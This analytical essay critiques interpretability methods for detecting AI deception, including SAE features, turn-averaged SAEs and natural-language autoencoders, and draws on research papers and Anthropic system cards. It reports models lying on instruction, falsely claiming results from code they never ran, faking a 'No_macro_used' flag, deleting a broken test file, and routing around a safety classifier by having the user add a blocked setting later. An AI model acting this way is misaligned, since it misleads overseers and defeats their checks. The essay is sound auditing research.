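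All 38 models lied at least once. This is a lenient measure, since a model that lies 20 per cent of the time has an 89 per cent chance of lying at least once in ten trials. Each model had between 2 and 30 trials. The prompt told the models to play ruthlessly and care only about winning, so the study doesn't measure how often models lie unprompted, as DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge. These instructions hardly matter for testing a lie detector, because the models' statements about their role were plainly false.

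The researchers then examined SAE features in one of Google's Gemma 2 models, using labels that another language model had written. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were dormant in most of the examples. One feature, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. This may not mean that it detects deception, because the whole game is about secrecy, and the paper doesn't report whether the feature was less active when a model admitted its role.

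They also tried to stop the lies by steering Llama 3.3 70B in a version of the game about snails and slugs. They selected more than 100 features by hand, most of them related to deception, identity or scheming, and turned them down or up as far as the software allowed. The model kept falsely claiming to be a snail. Turning down features for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas, so the steering tool worked.

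There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three features together sometimes prevented the lie but badly damaged the model's coherence. Amplifying a feature for articles and linking words in formal declarations made the model confess in the style of a public apology. Amplifying a feature for people falling for trickery could make the model lie on prompts it otherwise answered honestly. So at least one feature with a relevant label did affect lying, but not in a way that would help a safety team.

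DeLeeuw and colleagues did this work without a computing budget and call the findings preliminary. They don't say how often they tried each feature, so they could have missed one that made lying somewhat rarer. Their SAEs may also have lacked the right features, and the labels may have been wrong, so the results can't show that Llama has no internal representation of its own lies. They do show that an auditor could search a public SAE for "deception", find many plausible features, see that most of them don't activate, and wrongly conclude that the model is honest.

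### Marking the subject instead of the intent

In a second study in the same paper, the ranking came from the data instead of the labels. DeLeeuw and colleagues wrote 149 prompts that gave a model the chance to trade on inside information. They divided the responses into those that made the trade, those that found the trade but didn't make it, and the rest, which they counted as refusals. Then they ranked SAE features by

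|average activation when the model trades − average activation when it refuses|

In plots of the features' joint activity, trades and refusals formed fairly distinct clusters. The four top features the paper names concern quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. The researchers see these features as a sign that the SAE captures "meaningful ethical decision-making patterns". A simpler reading is that the features mark what the text is about. Prompts with more detail about quantities and orders might make a trade more likely, and they would activate these features whether or not the model intended to break the law.

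The design can't exclude this. The prompts were different combinations of phrases, so the two groups probably differed in wording as well as outcome. The responses seem to have come from a 70-billion-parameter model and the four labels from an SAE on an 8-billion-parameter one. If so, the labelled features couldn't reflect the larger model's intentions. The score also ignores how much a feature varies. A feature that averages 40 in trades and 36 in refusals scores 4, even if the two groups overlap almost completely. One that is always 0.5 in trades and 0 in refusals scores 0.5, although it separates them perfectly. The paper also gives no accuracy on held-out prompts.

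The party game and the trading study illustrate opposite errors. An auditor can suspect misconduct because a feature that marks the subject under discussion is active (a *false alarm*), or rule it out because a feature is inactive (*false reassurance*). Adjusting the activation threshold can't fix both, since lowering it to catch more lies also flags more text about lies.

The two errors also differ in how much a weak detector can tell an auditor. Let b be the share of transcripts that are deceptive, r the share of those that the feature flags, and f the share of honest transcripts that it flags. If the feature stays silent, the chance that the transcript is deceptive is

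b(1 − r) / (b(1 − r) + (1 − b)(1 − f))

Suppose that 1 per cent of transcripts are deceptive and that the feature flags 20 per cent of these and 1 per cent of the honest ones. A flag raises the chance of deception to about 17 per cent, which is well worth an auditor's time. The absence of a flag lowers it only to 0.8 per cent. If the feature caught 95 per cent of deceptive transcripts, the absence of a flag would lower the chance to 0.05 per cent. A feature can therefore provide useful leads even when the absence of a flag is almost no evidence of honesty, and an auditor can't interpret that absence without an estimate of r, the share of deceptive transcripts the feature flags.

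The April card contains an example of each error, or at least of the risk. Anthropic had to remove clusters in which features were active because of the subject matter, so such false alarms evidently occur. The remaining examples could have the same problem. A feature for security risks would presumably also be active while an authorised engineer inspected a process's memory, so its activity during the credential hunt doesn't show that the model regarded the hunt as illegitimate. Anthropic concludes only that the model represented its actions as potentially unsafe.

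Anthropic is less careful when it interprets the absence of active features. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search that exposed the answer to its task, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that the exposure was a genuine accident. It may well have been. In another episode, the model used macros despite instructions not to, and added an unused variable named "No_macro_used" with the value "True". In a third, it deleted a test file that its changes had broken. The verbaliser's descriptions repeatedly mentioned a grader in both of these episodes, on about 10 per cent of tokens in the third, but Anthropic found no SAE feature for awareness of a grader. It suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned one. If so, the absence of worrying features in the same SAE is only weak evidence that the exposure was accidental.

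### Fewer features, then none

Choosing the right features is difficult even for a developer with full access to its model. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), a collection of early results, members of the company's fellows programme gave two practical reasons. An SAE produces a separate list of active features for every token, so even short transcripts can yield thousands to millions of activations. Many features are also "boring", meaning that they concern syntax or particular words and have no bearing on safety. They said workarounds such as contrasting prompts had helped only to varying degrees.

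As a remedy, they propose averaging the model's activity over a whole turn of a conversation and training an SAE on the averages. If 100 features are active on each token, a turn of 1,000 tokens gives 100,000 activations to interpret, but a turn-averaged SAE gives only about 100. They tried this on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. When an assistant wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, the top features of an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the top feature of the turn-averaged SAE was about incorrect answers to number puzzles.

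A language model acting as judge preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77 per cent of the time. They were worse for picking out a turn from among ten, with 74 per cent accuracy compared with 95 per cent for ordinary features, which often name specific words. This loss of detail could matter in an audit, because the false claim about macros took up only a few tokens and averaging over a long turn might erase such a brief signal.

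By September, Anthropic had changed its approach. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports no SAE features in its section on the model's internals. Instead, an investigator based on Claude used a *natural language autoencoder*, which, like the verbaliser, turns the activity at a token into a written explanation. The investigator looked for explanations that differed from what the model had written or went beyond its behaviour. Behavioural monitoring supplied the transcripts it examined, whereas in April active features had determined which transcripts people read.

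This reduces false alarms, because each case begins with behaviour that already looked concerning. It does less to prevent false reassurance, since the investigator would seldom see a deception that the behavioural monitors missed. The new tool also has no fixed list of features, so it can't miss a concept just because an SAE never learned it. Selection can still mislead, however, because an investigator that searches 10,000 tokens for discrepancies will find about ten wrong explanations even if the error rate is only one in 1,000, and these may be the most striking results.

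In one of the September examples, the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and reported that one version "wins decisively" in its runs, though it could not run code. The transcript alone proves that the statement was false. According to the explanations, the model also represented the result as invented, which would make the statement a lie rather than a mistake. A useful control would be to test whether the explanations change in a session where the model really had run the game.

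The April card did include a comparison of this kind for awareness of being tested. The verbaliser's descriptions or the model's own words indicated such awareness in 7.6 per cent of turns in Anthropic's behavioural tests, but in only seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3 per cent) from employees' ordinary programming sessions. This suggests that the method doesn't detect test awareness indiscriminately, although Anthropic notes that false positives might be more common in real situations with higher stakes.

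The card for Mythos 5.2, which followed in November, puts numbers on a broader range of internal states. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 2 to 5 means that the evidence is weak, or that the state is present but unconnected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more requires a link to a concrete choice. For awareness of being tested, 43 per cent of the transcripts from behavioural tests scored at least 6, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. (The card also has a separate evaluation of "goal-guarding", as the contents of Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, show.)

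Separating a state that is merely present from one linked to a choice is an improvement, because it addresses the confusion between subject and intent. But the link rests on a judge's interpretation of the readouts. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The April card had tried to measure this by suppressing the relevant vectors and comparing the effect with that of suppressing irrelevant ones.

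### Features as a source of hypotheses

Auditors can reply to most of these criticisms that they use features only to decide where to look, not as proof, and then check what they find against the model's behaviour and other tools. If an audit works this way, a misleading label does little harm, as in the case where investigators used features to find a hidden objective.

Published practice meets this standard well for claims about behaviour. For every major episode in the April card, Anthropic describes what the model did, and the evidence that it concealed something is mainly its code and written reasoning. A program that erases itself would be alarming even without feature labels. The labels matter more when Anthropic infers how the model regarded its actions. For instance, when the model explained that it had seen the leaked answer unintentionally, a feature for rationalising theft was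 active, and Anthropic took this to suggest that the model regarded its explanation as a somewhat disingenuous excuse. The dual role of such features is a reason to doubt inferences like this one.

The checks against other tools are weaker than they appear. SAE features and the verbaliser both read the model's activity, so if that activity reflects the subject of a transcript, both can be wrong in the same way. When their results conflict, it isn't obvious which is right. In one session, a safety classifier blocked the model from adding a dangerous setting to a script, and the model planned to have the user add it later. Features for secrecy and policy violations were active, but the verbaliser described the plan as legitimate. Anthropic reconciled the two results by concluding that the features tracked the evasion of a check, not a belief that evasion was wrong. This is plausible, but Anthropic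 reached it after seeing both results and could probably have reconciled a different pair just as easily.

Steering is a more independent check, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a result that complicates its own labels. But Anthropic shows this test in detail for only one SAE feature in one transcript. For the episodes involving a suspected grader, it states that it did not test whether the internal awareness affected what the model wrote. A natural test of the other features would compare sessions in which the model acts without permission with near-identical sessions in which it has permission. Anthropic did something similar for emotion and persona vectors, comparing the steps before a destructive action with those before a harmless one in otherwise similar transcripts.

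The defence doesn't cover cases where a feature fails to activate, because they produce no hypothesis to check. The April card doesn't report what share of flagged transcripts turned out to be concerning or what share of known misconduct the features failed to flag, so readers can't estimate how much an absence of flags should reassure them. Anthropic could measure the second share by running the features on misconduct found in other ways. It could also have people read a random sample of unflagged transcripts. If they read 300 and found no deception, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of unflagged transcripts contain deception that a careful reader would recognise.
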